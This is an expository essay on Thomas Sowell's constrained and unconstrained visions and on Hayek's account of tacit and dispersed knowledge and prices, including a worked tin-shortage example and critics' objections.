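# Sowell's Constrained and Unconstrained Visions and the Problem of Tacit, Dispersed Knowledge

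## Sowell's two visions and their dispute about knowledge

In *A Conflict of Visions* (1987, revised 2007), the American economist Thomas Sowell argues that many political disputes of the past two centuries stem from two opposed views of what human beings can know and how well they can behave. People who hold one view want society to rely on explicit reasoning and deliberate design, while those who hold the other prefer to rely on markets, customs and legal traditions, which no one designed and no participant fully understands.

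The book opens with the puzzle that the same people keep opposing each other on issues with no evident connection, such as military spending, drug laws, monetary policy and education (chapter 1). A person's view on monetary policy, for example, is often a fair guide to their view on drug laws. Sowell thinks this happens too often to be chance and too untidily for anyone to have planned it.

Sowell argues that moral differences in politics mostly follow from a disagreement about how the world works. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who reviewed Sowell's book for The New York Review of Books in April 1988, describes two familiar explanations that Sowell rejects. One is that some people sympathise widely, with addicts and famine victims as well as with their neighbours, while others care mainly about their own group. The other is that people just differ about rights and obligations. Scanlon saw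 that if Sowell is right, political argument is less hopeless than it looks, because evidence can bear on beliefs about how the world works in a way that it can't bear on a bare difference of values. Sowell's explanation is also kinder to conservatives, who appear in it as "not hard-hearted, only hardheaded", in Scanlon's phrase.

### Sowell and his three books

Sowell came to these ideas from the left. According to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre where he has been a fellow for most of his career, he grew up in Harlem, dropped out of high school, delivered telegrams for Western Union and in his twenties found in Marx an explanation of the world around him. He later took a doctorate at the University of Chicago, where Milton Friedman's course on price theory introduced him to Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay on how an economy can draw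 on knowledge scattered among many people.

The essay impressed him, but he stayed a Marxist. His doubts began in the summer of 1960, when he was an intern at the US Department of Labor studying the sugar industry in Puerto Rico, where unemployment was rising. Unions and the department's experts blamed hurricanes. Sowell suspected the minimum wage, and asked for figures on how much cane had been standing in the fields before the storms. By his own account, his colleagues were appalled because the wage law brought the department a third of its income. He told Hazlett and Klausner, in *Interview with Thomas Sowell*, that criticism of his ideas in a Chicago classroom had been abstract, but seeing them in practice horrified him. His story isn't evidence about the effects of minimum wages, but it shows the worry that runs through his later work about who gets to decide and what happens to them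 if they are wrong.

*Knowledge and Decisions* (1980) turns that worry into a general theory. In a new preface to the book, Sowell (1996) says that people argue about which decision to make, when the more fundamental question is who should make it, under what incentives, and with what feedback to correct a mistake. He credits Hayek with inspiring the book. Hayek praised it in Reason under the headline *The Best Book on General Economics in Many a Year*. He regretted having put it aside to finish a book of his own, since reading it first would have sped up his work.

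*A Conflict of Visions* followed in 1987 and sets that argument aside to examine why people divide over such questions. *The Vision of the Anointed* (1995) returns to it with an attack on the thinking of America's liberal elite, which Publishers Weekly called a "broadside". In the preface to the revised edition of *A Conflict of Visions*, Sowell groups these two books with *The Quest for Cosmic Justice* (1999) as an informal trilogy and says that he left judging the visions to the other two.

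Some reviewers doubted Sowell's neutrality. Scanlon's review treated *A Conflict of Visions* as a general criticism of liberal thinking. Sowell wrote an angry letter to The New York Review of Books, challenging Scanlon to find one sentence in which Sowell himself, rather than a thinker he was paraphrasing, called either vision valid or invalid. Scanlon replied that Sowell's sympathies were still plain. He had counted the phrase "surrogate decision-makers" at least sixteen times in 135 pages, and doubted that anyone it described would choose it. Kirkus Reviews also found that the book fell short of objectivity. Donner (2026), a more sympathetic reader, grants in *Thomas Sowell's Hayekian Liberalism* that Sowell attempts neutrality in the 1987 book, but adds that he clearly sides with one vision in interviews and other works.

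Both sides of this quarrel seem to have a point. Sowell keeps his verdicts out of the text and reports each camp's objections to the other, but his vocabulary comes mostly from the vision he shares. That is a reason to trust his account of that vision rather more than his account of its rival, and to check the rival's case against its proponents' own writing.

### What a vision is

Sowell uses *vision* to mean a sense of how the world works that a person has before forming any explicit theory, not a dream or an ideal. A vision is about causes, and it is closer to a hunch than to reasoning. Someone who feels that a spirit must be moving the leaves has a vision of why leaves move, before anyone has worked out a doctrine of spirits. People form a theory later, when they ask what else would have to be true if causes worked that way, and they can then test the theory against evidence.

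In Sowell's account, everyone needs visions because nobody has time to test more than a small part of what they believe. He gives the example of a doctor who is conservative about medicine and liberal about politics, or the reverse. The doctor has real knowledge of medicine but may vote according to an untested vision.

### Smith's earthquake and Godwin's thousand men

Sowell introduces his two visions through two eighteenth-century British writers (chapter 2). Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), imagines that an earthquake has swallowed all of China and asks how a humane European with no connection to the place would react. Smith thinks he would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculate about the effect on European trade. Then he would go back to his business and sleep soundly that night, though he would not sleep at all if he expected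 to lose his little finger the next day.

Smith takes the man's self-centredness as given, without scolding him or planning to reform him, and asks how such people often manage to behave decently. He argues that they sometimes sacrifice their own interests to the greater interests of others because they care about honour, principle and their own good opinion of themselves. These motives get results that love of distant strangers would not. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he similarly argues that competition leads merchants to serve the public while they pursue profit.

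William Godwin, an English philosopher and early anarchist, started from a different idea of what people could become. In his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he wrote that if an action would benefit a thousand people, he ought to remember that he was "only an atom in the comparison" and reason accordingly. Godwin knew that most people did not behave like this, but he believed they had the capacity to do so. He thought that systems of reward and punishment stunted this capacity by training people to ask what they would gain. Intention therefore mattered a great deal to him. He called intended benefit virtue, intended harm vice and unintended harm negligence. Sowell notes that this scheme has no category for unintended benefit, which is central to Smith's economics.

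For Sowell, Smith represents the *constrained vision*, the view that human knowledge and virtue are so limited that society must rely on evolved processes and accept trade-offs. Godwin represents the *unconstrained vision*, the view that people can use reason and good will to understand social problems and solve them directly.

In Sowell's terms, a trade-off means accepting a disadvantage indefinitely for the sake of something worth more. A solution is a state in which nobody has to make the trade-off any longer, even if reaching it took large sacrifices. Smith's reliance on honour and profit is a trade-off, because the European still cares more about his finger than about China and somebody has to maintain the incentives. Godwin hoped for a solution, in which people would do right because it was right and would not need the incentives.

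Whether people expect solutions or only trade-offs affects what they try to explain and how they think government should be designed. Those who expect solutions look for the causes of war, poverty and crime, while those who expect only trade-offs tend to find peace, wealth and obedience to law more surprising and look for what sustains them. *The Federalist Papers*, which defended the proposed US Constitution in 1787 and 1788, argued that each branch of government should check the others because people in office could be expected to abuse power. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and supporter of the French Revolution, thought such counterweights only made government more complicated and more burdensome to the people.

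The two camps also disagree about how much sacrifice change can justify. If a permanent solution is possible, reaching it may justify great sacrifice, since the benefit never stops. Thomas Jefferson wrote of the French Revolution that he would rather have seen "half the earth desolated" than have it fail, though he changed his mind as the deaths mounted.

The two sides can agree on the physical facts and still disagree completely. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, held that population would always press against the supply of food. Godwin accepted that people need to eat and that they could, in principle, multiply beyond what the land could support. He disagreed with Malthus about human conduct, because he didn't think people would actually do so.

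Sowell calls the visions "abstractions of convenience", the ends of a continuum that may well have more than one dimension, and says that practically no one thinks human beings are wholly limited or wholly unlimited. Some thinkers fit neither type. In Sowell's reading, Karl Marx took a constrained view of much of the past and an unconstrained view of much of the future, while John Stuart Mill made sweeping unconstrained statements and then withdrew much of them with provisos. The visions don't line up with left and right either. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Sowell noted that the unconstrained side includes Godwin, an anarchist, George Bernard Shaw, a socialist, and Rousseau, whom few liberals or conservatives would want on their side. Because the scheme can't place Marx or Mill, it is a doubtful way to sort people, but it may still be a good way to isolate one thing they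 disagree about.

### Four terms

Part of that disagreement concerns knowledge. Sowell's constrained thinkers believe that no one person knows nearly enough to run a society, so social processes must combine what many people know. His unconstrained thinkers put more faith in well-trained people who state their reasons openly (chapter 3). Readers need four terms to follow the dispute.

*Articulated* knowledge is knowledge that a person can state and others can examine. A bus timetable is an example, because anyone can read it and check it by waiting at the stop. Sowell uses the phrase *articulated rationality* to extend the idea to reasoning whose grounds are stated.

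*Tacit* knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. A baker can tell from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, but a beginner can learn only part of that skill from even the best recipe.

*Dispersed* knowledge exists only as fragments that many people hold. For example, a city's drivers and residents together know where most of the free parking spaces are, though none of them knows of more than a few. Hayek begins his 1945 essay by saying that if we had all the relevant information about people's preferences and the available means, finding the best use of those means would be purely a matter of logic. Nobody has all this information, and the *knowledge problem* is how a society can still use knowledge that no single person has.

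A *spontaneous order* is a regular pattern that results from human action but not from anyone's design. For example, people crossing a park each take the easiest route, which wears down the grass and makes that route easier still, until there is a path that no one planned. Languages and markets are larger examples. The term is neutral and also applies to undesirable patterns such as traffic jams.

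Tacit knowledge and dispersed knowledge are different, though they are easily confused. The prices that all the shops in a town are charging today are dispersed knowledge, because no one has the complete list. They are not tacit, because each price is a number on a label, and one person could write them all down, though some would change before she finished. The last violin maker in the district, who taps a piece of spruce and knows how thin to carve it, has tacit knowledge. One person has all of it, so it is not dispersed, but what the maker could dictate would not enable anyone else to do the work. An apprentice might learn it over several years at the bench.

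So a faster way of gathering reports would help with the shops but do little for the violins. Knowledge is often both dispersed and tacit, as when each farmer in a valley has a feel for his own fields that he could not write down. Sowell groups prices and traditions together as largely inarticulate ways of passing on experience (chapter 3). But a price is an explicit number, and only the reasons behind it go unstated. With many traditions, people may be unable to state even the skill or judgement involved. An argument that works for prices therefore needs a separate defence when applied to traditions.

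The practical difficulty is sharpest with customs. Suppose nobody in a village lets cattle onto the common before a certain date, and nobody can say why. Godwin would drop the rule unless someone could give a reason for it. Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish politician whom Sowell groups with Smith, would presume that the rule was useful and change it only reluctantly. Even Burke did not defer to everything old, and he made proposals against slavery. Scanlon argues in a review that if old customs contain wisdom, it is presumably because people in the past kept the ones that served them well and dropped the others. Villagers who keep a rule only because it is old are no longer making that selection, so on this argument deference requires judgement too. This leaves open the question of when a person or a government should defer to a practice or process that nobody can fully justify.

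## What each vision counts as knowledge and reason

Whether the villagers' unexplained rule about cattle deserves deference depends partly on whether it counts as knowledge. Sowell thinks the two camps define knowledge differently, and that this causes much of their disagreement over who should run things (chapter 3). In the constrained vision, knowledge includes habits, aversions and attractions as well as words and numbers, and anyone who has grown up in a society has plenty of it. In the unconstrained vision, knowledge is what a person can state and defend, which takes education and practice, so a minority holds most of it.

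Hayek wrote that the difference between the knowledge the wisest and the most ignorant person can deliberately use is "comparatively insignificant" beside all the knowledge a civilisation uses. If so, leaving decisions to the wise gains very little and wastes what everybody else knows. Godwin contrasted "cultivated" minds with "persons of narrow views", and wanted educated people to guide others until they caught up.

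How knowledge is defined also affects how much weight the opinions of the young should carry. Condorcet wrote that a young man leaving school had more real knowledge than the greatest geniuses of the seventeenth century could have gained by long study. Adam Smith thought it unbecoming for the young to be as confident as the old. Condorcet has a good case if knowledge means something like geometry, but a weaker one if it includes knowing whom to trust, which a school-leaver has barely begun to learn.

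Both visions accept that experts exist. Hayek granted that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, but he denied that this entitles them to overrule people on matters those people know firsthand.

The constrained vision defines knowledge broadly enough to include habits and aversions whether or not they are sound. The definition covers people's avoidance of meat that smells off, but it also covers the avoidance of neighbours of a different religion, which has been common too. Constrained thinkers reply that competition among practices eliminates the ones that don't work, but that is a claim about history and needs its own evidence.

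### Persons x and y

Sowell makes the dispute clearer by imagining two contemporaries. Person x holds their society's prevailing views but can say little to defend them. Person y is better educated and argues better. In the village, x keeps the cattle off the common until the customary date, and y is a reformer who has asked why and been given no reason.

Godwin would compare the two living people, x and y, and conclude that y's view should win because y reasons better, however old the rule is. Burke would treat x as the latest in a line of generations, which Sowell labels *a* to *w*, and as carrying their experience without being able to recite it. Since y alone is then up against everything that *a* to *w* learned, x may deserve to win even after losing the debate. Sowell stresses that constrained thinkers seldom deny that y is cleverer, but they don't think cleverness settles the matter.

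Sowell also thinks the two sides misdescribe each other's view of the past. Unconstrained thinkers tend to pick a single earlier generation and ask why the dead should rule the living. Chief Justice Earl Warren, for example, wrote that modern circumstances lay beyond the wisdom of even the wisest of America's founders. That is a fair point against relying on one generation, but it doesn't answer someone who is appealing to all past generations together.

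But x wins only if some of the earlier villagers learned something, perhaps by letting the cattle out too soon and ruining the grass. Their successors must also have passed the lesson on intact, and the land and animals must still be similar enough for it to apply. If *a* chose the date because it was a saint's day and everyone from *b* to *w* copied it, x is relying on one person's guess.

The comparison also counts twenty-three generations of ancestors for x and none for y, although y learned from the people she grew up among too. Burke said he couldn't separate what he had learned from others from the results of his own thinking, and presumably the same was true of Godwin. A reformer born in the village inherits what *a* to *w* learned, just as x does, and has also looked for reasons. The argument works best against a y who rejects whatever she can't put into words, and has much less force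 against one who gives an old practice some weight and then examines it.

### Two meanings of "reason"

When the reformer says that there is no reason for the rule, she could mean by "reason" either a cause or something that a person can state when asked to justify a belief or an action. Water expands when it freezes for a reason in the first sense, and it did so before anyone knew what the reason was.

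According to Sowell, the lower a thinker's estimate of human abilities, the wider the gap between there being a reason for something and anyone being able to state it. For Godwin the gap is small, because a careful person should be able to state any good reason for a custom. For Hayek a custom may have excellent effects through causes that nobody has traced. So the fact that nobody can give a reason for a rule is strong evidence against it on Godwin's assumptions but weak evidence on Hayek's.

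Godwin's side has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on such a high opinion of human reason. Even if a rule has hidden reasons behind it, people can decide only on the reasons they know. A villager who can't say why the rule works can't distinguish it from one that never worked. The constrained reply is that a long record of tolerable results is itself a reason anyone can state, even if no one knows the mechanism. Today Burke might give the example of aspirin, which people took on that basis long before pharmacologists explained how it works.

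Sowell contrasts articulated rationality with *systemic rationality*. A process is systemically rational when its results suit its circumstances, whether or not any participant understands why. His main example is a market, where prices adjust to new tastes and techniques although no buyer or seller is trying to adjust the economy.

Finding a cause for a practice doesn't show that the practice is good, since famines and cartels have causes too. In *Unconstrained Ideology*, a hostile review of Sowell's book, Kupers argues that the constrained vision reasons in a circle here. Its holders infer that a practice is useful because it has survived, then explain its survival by its usefulness. If circumstances change and a new practice takes over, they can say that the new one suits the new circumstances, so no outcome could count against their view. The objection succeeds wherever survival is the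 only evidence of usefulness. A defender can answer it by measuring the benefit separately, for example by weighing the hay, but Sowell's two chapters contain no such measurements.

### Language as the model

Sowell's purest example of systemic rationality is language (chapter 4). Small children infer complicated rules that nobody has fully explained to them, and grammarians write the rules down only afterwards. Speakers plan their own sentences but not the language as a whole. Sowell acknowledges that people can design a language, as someone did with Esperanto, but he says evolved languages work better because they draw on more experience than any committee could have and serve more purposes than it could list. They also change constantly, as speakers take up some innovations and ignore others.

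Kupers answers that modern linguists describe how a particular group of people communicates, and that none would call a grammar the best possible set of rules for its speakers. This objection partly misses Sowell's argument, which requires only the weaker claim that evolved languages are better than designed ones. But Esperanto is poor evidence even for that claim. People mostly learn a language because others already speak it, so a newly designed one would struggle to attract speakers however good it was.

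Language is also an unusually favorable example for Sowell, because nearly all speakers gain from sharing a convention, and a speaker whom nobody understands finds out at once. Other inherited arrangements benefit some people at the expense of others. Kupers asks what was functional about the system in apartheid South Africa, and for whom. That seems to me the right question to ask of any argument that moves from grammar to law, and Sowell's analogy offers no way to answer it.

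### Judges and the cost of changing one's mind

Sowell makes that move in law, among other fields. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1902 to 1932, wrote that the life of the law had been experience rather than logic. He thought a sound judgment could rest on impressions the judge could not untangle. He also wanted judges to stay close to the words of the Constitution. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called instead for "an activist court" and "a fusion of constitutional law and moral theory". He called the idea that ethics advances by an invisible hand a "silly faith".

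This reflects a disagreement about what Sowell calls process costs. Godwin asked why a judge who has heard the evidence should obey people who wrote the rule before the case arose. He objected to promises on the same ground, because a person who decides today what to do in two months is choosing to act on less information than they would have by then.

Those who hold the constrained vision favor keeping to rules and promises because other people plan around them. A judge who decides every case afresh may decide some of them better, but people can no longer predict what the courts will do, so more of them end up in court. Hayek therefore wanted judges to apply a settled rule even where the result looked wholly undesirable. The choice depends on how much later knowledge improves decisions and how much everyone loses when commitments are unreliable. Burke thought one person's extra knowledge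 was worth very little, while Godwin thought it was worth a great deal. Sowell shows clearly why they disagree, but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

Holmes fits the constrained vision less neatly than Sowell suggests. He deferred to the decisions of legislatures, which make law deliberately, and he wanted to respect the words of the Constitution, which a convention drafted.

Kupers raises the more general objection that somebody has to interpret inherited rules. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that copyright includes a right of first publication, although Kupers says neither the statute nor earlier cases had clearly said so. A large society needs many interpreters, and one of them must have the last word. Kupers thinks this brings back the ruling elite that the constrained vision was supposed to avoid, and that appealing to unwritten tradition may leave that elite freer than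 a written text would. I think he is right that inherited rules can't remove discretion, but they can still narrow it. A judge who has to explain a departure from precedent has fewer options than one who need only ask, as Warren reportedly did, whether a result is right and good.

Constrained thinkers judge justice by procedure because of the same doubts about foresight. To them, a foot race is fair if everyone runs under the same conditions, even if the same person always wins. Unconstrained thinkers judge justice by results and quote Anatole France's remark that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Kupers points out that some results are also starting conditions. A six-year-old's poverty is an outcome of the economy, but the child hasn't competed in it yet, so someone who cares only about fair procedure still has grounds to help.

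### Sincerity and fidelity

If a person can work out what would be best for society, it matters a great deal whether they are honestly trying to achieve it, so Godwin put sincerity near the centre of morality. If nobody can work this out reliably, good intentions matter less, and *fidelity*, Sowell's term for doing the job that others are counting on you to do, matters more.

In Sowell's business example, the unconstrained view holds that a manager should consider society's needs when hiring and investing. On the constrained view, the manager knows how to run one firm, has charge of other people's savings, and should leave the wider results to competition. The constrained view also holds that scholars should teach their students how to think, and shouldn't steer them towards conclusions the scholars sincerely believe would benefit society.

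Sowell uses this to explain why the two sides treat their opponents differently. Constrained thinkers readily grant that their opponents mean well, because they don't think good intentions count for much. Burke said that people may do the worst of things without being the worst of men. Unconstrained thinkers see granting sincerity as a large concession, so they more often look for an opponent's "real" motives. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel's moral attitude changed with his view of judicial activism. He accepted "statesmanlike deviousness" in a good cause while he defended activism, but after he turned against it he wrote of a judge's moral duty to obey the Constitution.

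Fidelity gives less guidance when roles conflict, as Kupers notes, or when people dispute what a role includes. An accountant who discovers that her employer is cheating customers has duties to the firm, her profession and the law, and she can't choose among them by resolving to be faithful.

### Who decides, and what corrects them

*A Conflict of Visions* explains why people trust different processes, but it gives little help in choosing between two actual institutions. *Knowledge and Decisions* (1980) helps more with that choice. Hayek wrote in *Reason* that it carried his approach into fields he had never considered. Sowell starts from the observation that families, firms, courts and agencies make decisions, rather than "society", and he asks of each who decides and what corrects mistakes.

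A head office almost never has all the knowledge its branches have, even if it has all their powers. Some knowledge is cheaper to gather centrally, because if five branches each commissioned the same statistical study, the firm would pay for it five times. Other knowledge, such as whether a supplier is reliable or a manager is competent, is easier to gather locally. Most decisions need both kinds, and Sowell offers no general rule for balancing them. He does say that decisions get worse when the people with the power to make them lack the relevant knowledge, and that subordinates who know more than their superiors can often evade orders.

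Sowell illustrates this with steel and grapes. An expert can specify from a distance what steel will come from given ore, coal and temperatures, but nobody a hundred miles away can tell whether last week's grapes are still good. Although he is a critic of planning, Sowell grants that several countries planned steel production successfully from the centre, and he thinks this difference in knowledge explains why centrally planned farming had chronic trouble. The comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge, however, because communist governments also took farmers' land and left them little reason to work hard.

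Knowledge doesn't help much if the people in charge have reasons to ignore it. Sowell observes that regulators often earn less than people in the industry they regulate, and later take jobs there. He expects any regulator in that position to be lenient, so he would change the incentives before replacing the officials. Moving a decision to someone else can also change the options. Before compulsory schooling, a family chose how much education to buy, and afterwards it could only obey the law or break it.

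In *A Review Essay About Knowledge and Decisions*, Havender, a biochemist who followed US regulation, found feedback the most useful part of Sowell's scheme. Havender quotes Sowell's view that feedback is socially effective only if decision-makers can't safely ignore it. A firm that misjudges its customers loses money whether or not it admits the mistake, but an agency can hold a hearing and carry on as before. The hearing may also mislead the agency, because existing truckers and sitting tenants attend, while firms that might have entered the trade and people who might move to town next year do not.

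Havender's best case is saccharin. When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener because of cancer in laboratory animals, it received tens of thousands of letters of protest, more than it had ever received. The agency gave the letters little weight against the expert evidence. Congress also got many letters, and because its members had to run for reelection, they quickly postponed the ban.

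This shows that Congress was more responsive, not that it was better informed. The letter-writers knew how much they valued saccharin, but they couldn't tell from experience whether it slightly raised their risk of cancer. The US government dropped it from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000 because researchers had found that the tumours in rats arose in a way that didn't apply to people. Political feedback allowed time for that research, but the correction came from articulated knowledge, as had the claim it corrected.

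Most of Havender's examples count against government agencies, but Sowell's questions can also reveal problems with markets. A factory's accounts may show no sign that its smoke is making the neighbours ill. The questions were also useful in the 2023 debate over a proposed US federal rule against noncompete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. Truth on the Market's *Knowledge, Decisions, and Noncompetes* (2023) argued that economists were debating the clauses' effects and lawyers the rule's legality, while both ignored who would decide and how their knowledge would develop. A national agency may be slow to notice a mistake, but leaving the matter to private contracts also has a feedback problem, because workers who sign a noncompete may not learn how it limits them until a better job comes up years later.

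Sowell ranks the question of who decides above that of what is best, but the two are hard to separate completely, because judging whether an institution corrects its mistakes requires some idea of what counts as a mistake.

### Where description becomes advocacy

*Knowledge and Decisions* openly argues for one position, while *A Conflict of Visions* is supposed to describe two. Sowell defended the latter in The New York Review of Books by saying he was only paraphrasing each side, and that is true of much of chapters 3 and 4. For instance, the praise of evolved languages appears under the heading "The Constrained Vision", and he presents Godwin's case against binding promises clearly and without sneering.

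This account doesn't cover everything. Dworkin holds that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. Sowell infers that only very unequal intellectual and moral standing could justify imposing equality on people, but Dworkin could reject that inference. Someone may deny that a majority has the right to keep a minority down without thinking himself wiser than the majority. The comparison of x and y is also one-sided, because it grants an inheritance only to x.

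Kupers complains that Sowell has built a "straw vision" by making rule by an elite essential to the unconstrained side. A 2009 Econlib post that is friendlier to Sowell draws the contrast in much the same terms. It says constrained thinkers believe that reformers are no wiser than the people they are trying to reform, and lack those people's local and historical knowledge. Kupers thinks this contrast leaves out a third possibility, in which a community investigates its own problems together while keeping most of its shared rules in place.

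The villagers could fence off a corner of the common, let some cattle into it early for a few years, and compare the grass. They would be using articulated reason without handing the decision to an outsider, and the custom would stay in force everywhere else. Burke comes close to this in a passage Sowell quotes, recommending slow changes in which the result of each step guides the next. The plan also does well on the questions from *Knowledge and Decisions*, because the people deciding know the land and will lose their own grazing if they are wrong. A country would find it much harder to try out a currency or a constitution in one area first.

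## Hayek on prices and dispersed knowledge

The buyers and producers of a whole economy can't meet to pool what they know, as villagers who want to try a new grazing date can, and most of them have never heard of one another. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, Hayek studied how their decisions could still fit together. He concluded that prices convey much of the information people need, and other economists have since tried to prove, limit and test that claim.

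### Plans that have to fit together

In *Economics and knowledge*, Hayek (1937) began by asking what economists mean when they say that an economy is in equilibrium. For one person the idea is simple, since her actions are in equilibrium when they all belong to a single plan. In a society many people plan separately, and each counts on the others to do certain things. In Hayek's example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses while families save to buy them. If the brickmakers are preparing for a hundred houses and the families have saved for seventy, somebody's plan will fail even if nothing unexpected happens. Equilibrium in this sense means that people's plans are compatible, so that what each person expects of the others is correct.

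Economists usually explained equilibrium, the state in which people's plans are compatible, by assuming a perfect market in which everyone instantly learns everything relevant. Hayek objected that this assumes what economists ought to explain, which is how people who each have only bits of knowledge learn enough to make their plans compatible. He called this the problem of the division of knowledge, thought it at least as important as the division of labour, and admitted that economists knew very little about how the learning happens.

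Hayek's 1937 paper also contains two cautions that his admirers don't always repeat. First, plans can be compatible because people are ignorant. A brickmaker who never hears of a better clay has no reason to change his plan, so it fits with everyone else's even though it could be better. Second, Hayek thought knowing prices was only a small part of the problem, because people also have to know how goods can be obtained and used.

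### The argument of 1945

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* gives prices a much larger part. Its argument runs in seven steps.

1. Nobody has all the facts that a plan for the whole economy would need.
2. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, not general rules. Hayek's examples include the shipper who finds cargo for half-empty steamers and the estate agent who knows what happens to be available this month.
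3. Such knowledge can't go into statistics without losing what makes it useful. To produce a total, a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the difference may decide what someone should do with them.
4. Economic problems arise from change. If everything went as people expected, they could follow an old plan indefinitely. In practice managers struggle every day to hold costs down, and goods keep arriving because one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver.
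5. The people who know the local circumstances should therefore make the decisions, since they can act on changes in time.
6. Those people also need news from elsewhere, but not much of it. A manufacturer needn't know why one size of screw has become scarce, only how much harder it is to get than the alternatives.
7. Prices supply that news in condensed form.

Hayek argues that the dispute is about who should plan, since a firm that orders next year's timber is planning too. The answer depends on whether a central authority can gather more of the relevant knowledge than separate planners can use with some outside help.

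The claim about statistics doesn't fully support the conclusion about local decisions. A branch manager can tell head office that a particular machine is idle, and that report isn't a statistic. Head office can't use such reports because there are too many of them and they go out of date, but both obstacles depend on technology. Tacit knowledge is a harder obstacle, but that is a separate argument. The last step is only that prices can coordinate local decisions, which is a weaker claim than readers sometimes suppose. Large firms do much of this coordination internally by giving instructions. In 1945 Hayek made the fairly modest claim that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features even the market's critics valued, such as people's freedom to choose their work.

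### A shortage of tin

Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarcer because a mine somewhere in the world has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Most users never learn which happened, but they all have to manage with less.

Suppose user A makes solder and has few substitutes for tin, while user B makes boxes and can switch to other materials. At a price of P, A buys 60 − 2P units of tin and B buys 80 − 4P, for a total of 140 − 6P. With 80 units on sale, the price is 10 and each user buys 40. Then supply falls to 62. At the old price the two users still want 80, so sellers run short and raise the price to 13, where 140 − 6P equals 62. A now buys 34 units, 6 fewer than before, and B buys 28, which is 12 fewer.

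An official who knew nothing about either business might think it fairest to cut both by the same percentage, which would leave each with 31.

| | A's tin | B's tin | Value of A's last unit | Value of B's last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Price rises to 13 | 34 | 28 | 13 | 13 |
| Equal percentage cut | 31 | 31 | 14.50 | 12.25 |

Under the equal cut, A's last unit of tin is worth more to A than B's last unit is to B, so moving tin from B to A would produce a gain. Moving three units would give A uses worth 41.25 and take uses worth 37.875 from B, a net gain of 3.375 that the equal cut misses.

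This waste is small compared with the 207 in uses that the two users lose to the shortage even when the price divides the tin. The equal cut adds less than 2 per cent to that loss. But the waste grows faster than the shortage. If supply fell by 36 units instead of 18, the equal cut would waste 13.5, four times as much. The waste would also grow if the users differed more, for instance if A had no substitute for tin.

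The official could have ordered the right cuts if A and B had told him their demand formulas and kept them up to date. A price makes this reporting unnecessary. When B switches to other materials, their prices rise, and the people who use them economise without ever hearing about the mine. Hayek was impressed that tens of thousands of people would use less tin although nobody had issued an order and only a handful knew the cause.

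The sellers don't have to hit on 13 at once, either. If they overshoot to 14, A wants 32 units and B wants 24, and six units stay unsold until the price comes down. Even at the wrong price, B cuts back twice as much as A, as it should. In *AI at Your Side*, the economist Sebastian Galiani makes the general point that prices needn't be exactly right, as long as they move in the right direction and carry some information about local scarcity. He thinks the argument therefore holds even though bubbles occur. It clearly holds for overshooting, but it is weaker for a speculative boom that raises a price when nothing has become scarcer, because then the price is moving in the wrong direction as well as being at the wrong level.

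### What the price of tin leaves out

Hayek thought it significant that users needn't know why tin has become scarce. That saves them effort, but it also means they can't tell from the price whether a mine has closed or a cartel is withholding tin. Suppose every mine is working and the sellers agree to hold back 18 units. The price rises to 13, and A and B economise exactly as before, but without good reason. The sellers gain, since 62 units at 13 bring in 806, while 80 units at 10 brought in 800. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) names monopolies and governments that fix prices as the usual causes of distorted prices. So he didn't overlook market power, but his case for trusting a price depends on competition among the sellers, and the price itself isn't evidence that they are competing.

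Costs that fall on outsiders, or externalities, cause a different problem. Suppose A's factory does 2 worth of damage to its neighbours for every unit of tin it melts. With that damage included, the best division of the 62 units gives A about 31.3 and B about 30.7. The market gives them 34 and 28, and the official's crude equal cut comes much closer. A tax of 2 on each unit that A melts would correct this while leaving A and B to make their own decisions. But the government would have to find out that the figure is 2, and nobody buys or sells the neighbours' clean air, so it has no market price. Hayek's argument gives some reason to doubt that officials will get the figure right, but no reason to choose zero, which is also an estimate of the damage and in this case less accurate than 1 or 3.

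The price of 13 reflects what A and B can pay as well as how much they need the tin. If A made trophies for rich collectors and B made food cans for a poor town, the tin would still go to the trophies at the same figures. Hayek accepts this in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of his 1968 lecture. He says a market doesn't generally ensure that the ends most people regard as more important come first, because it serves no single ranking of ends.

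Galiani would deal with unequal means by giving people money and leaving prices alone, and he points to rent control as a warning. He cites research by Diamond, McQuade and Qian on San Francisco, where landlords responded to wider rent control by withdrawing many homes from the rental market, which pushed rents up elsewhere. The same research found that rent control helped the tenants it covered stay in their homes, though at other tenants' expense.

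Hayek goes further than Galiani and objects to correcting incomes as well as prices. He argues that people learn from a fall in pay that their work has become less useful to others, and that a government that makes up the loss removes their reason to move. This is a good argument against protecting the wages of a particular trade. It is much weaker against a payment that people receive whatever job they do, because they could still use the difference in pay between jobs as a guide.

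### How much people have to tell each other

Hayek said that prices let people coordinate while knowing very little, and from the 1950s the economist Leonid Hurwicz and others tried to make this claim precise. They asked how many numbers people would have to exchange to reach an efficient outcome, one in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

Suppose two people can trade apples for bread. An outsider announces one price and one quantity, and each person privately checks whether they would choose that trade at that price. If both would, the trade is efficient. The outsider announced only two numbers, and neither person had to describe how they would value every possible combination of apples and bread.

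Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, proved that in a certain class of economies no other procedure can work with fewer numbers than competitive prices do. J. S. Jordan strengthened the result in *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely* (1982). He considered every decentralised procedure for exchanging goods that reaches efficient outcomes, leaves each person at least as well off as they started, and meets some technical conditions. He proved that the competitive market is the only one of these procedures whose messages have the smallest possible number of dimensions.

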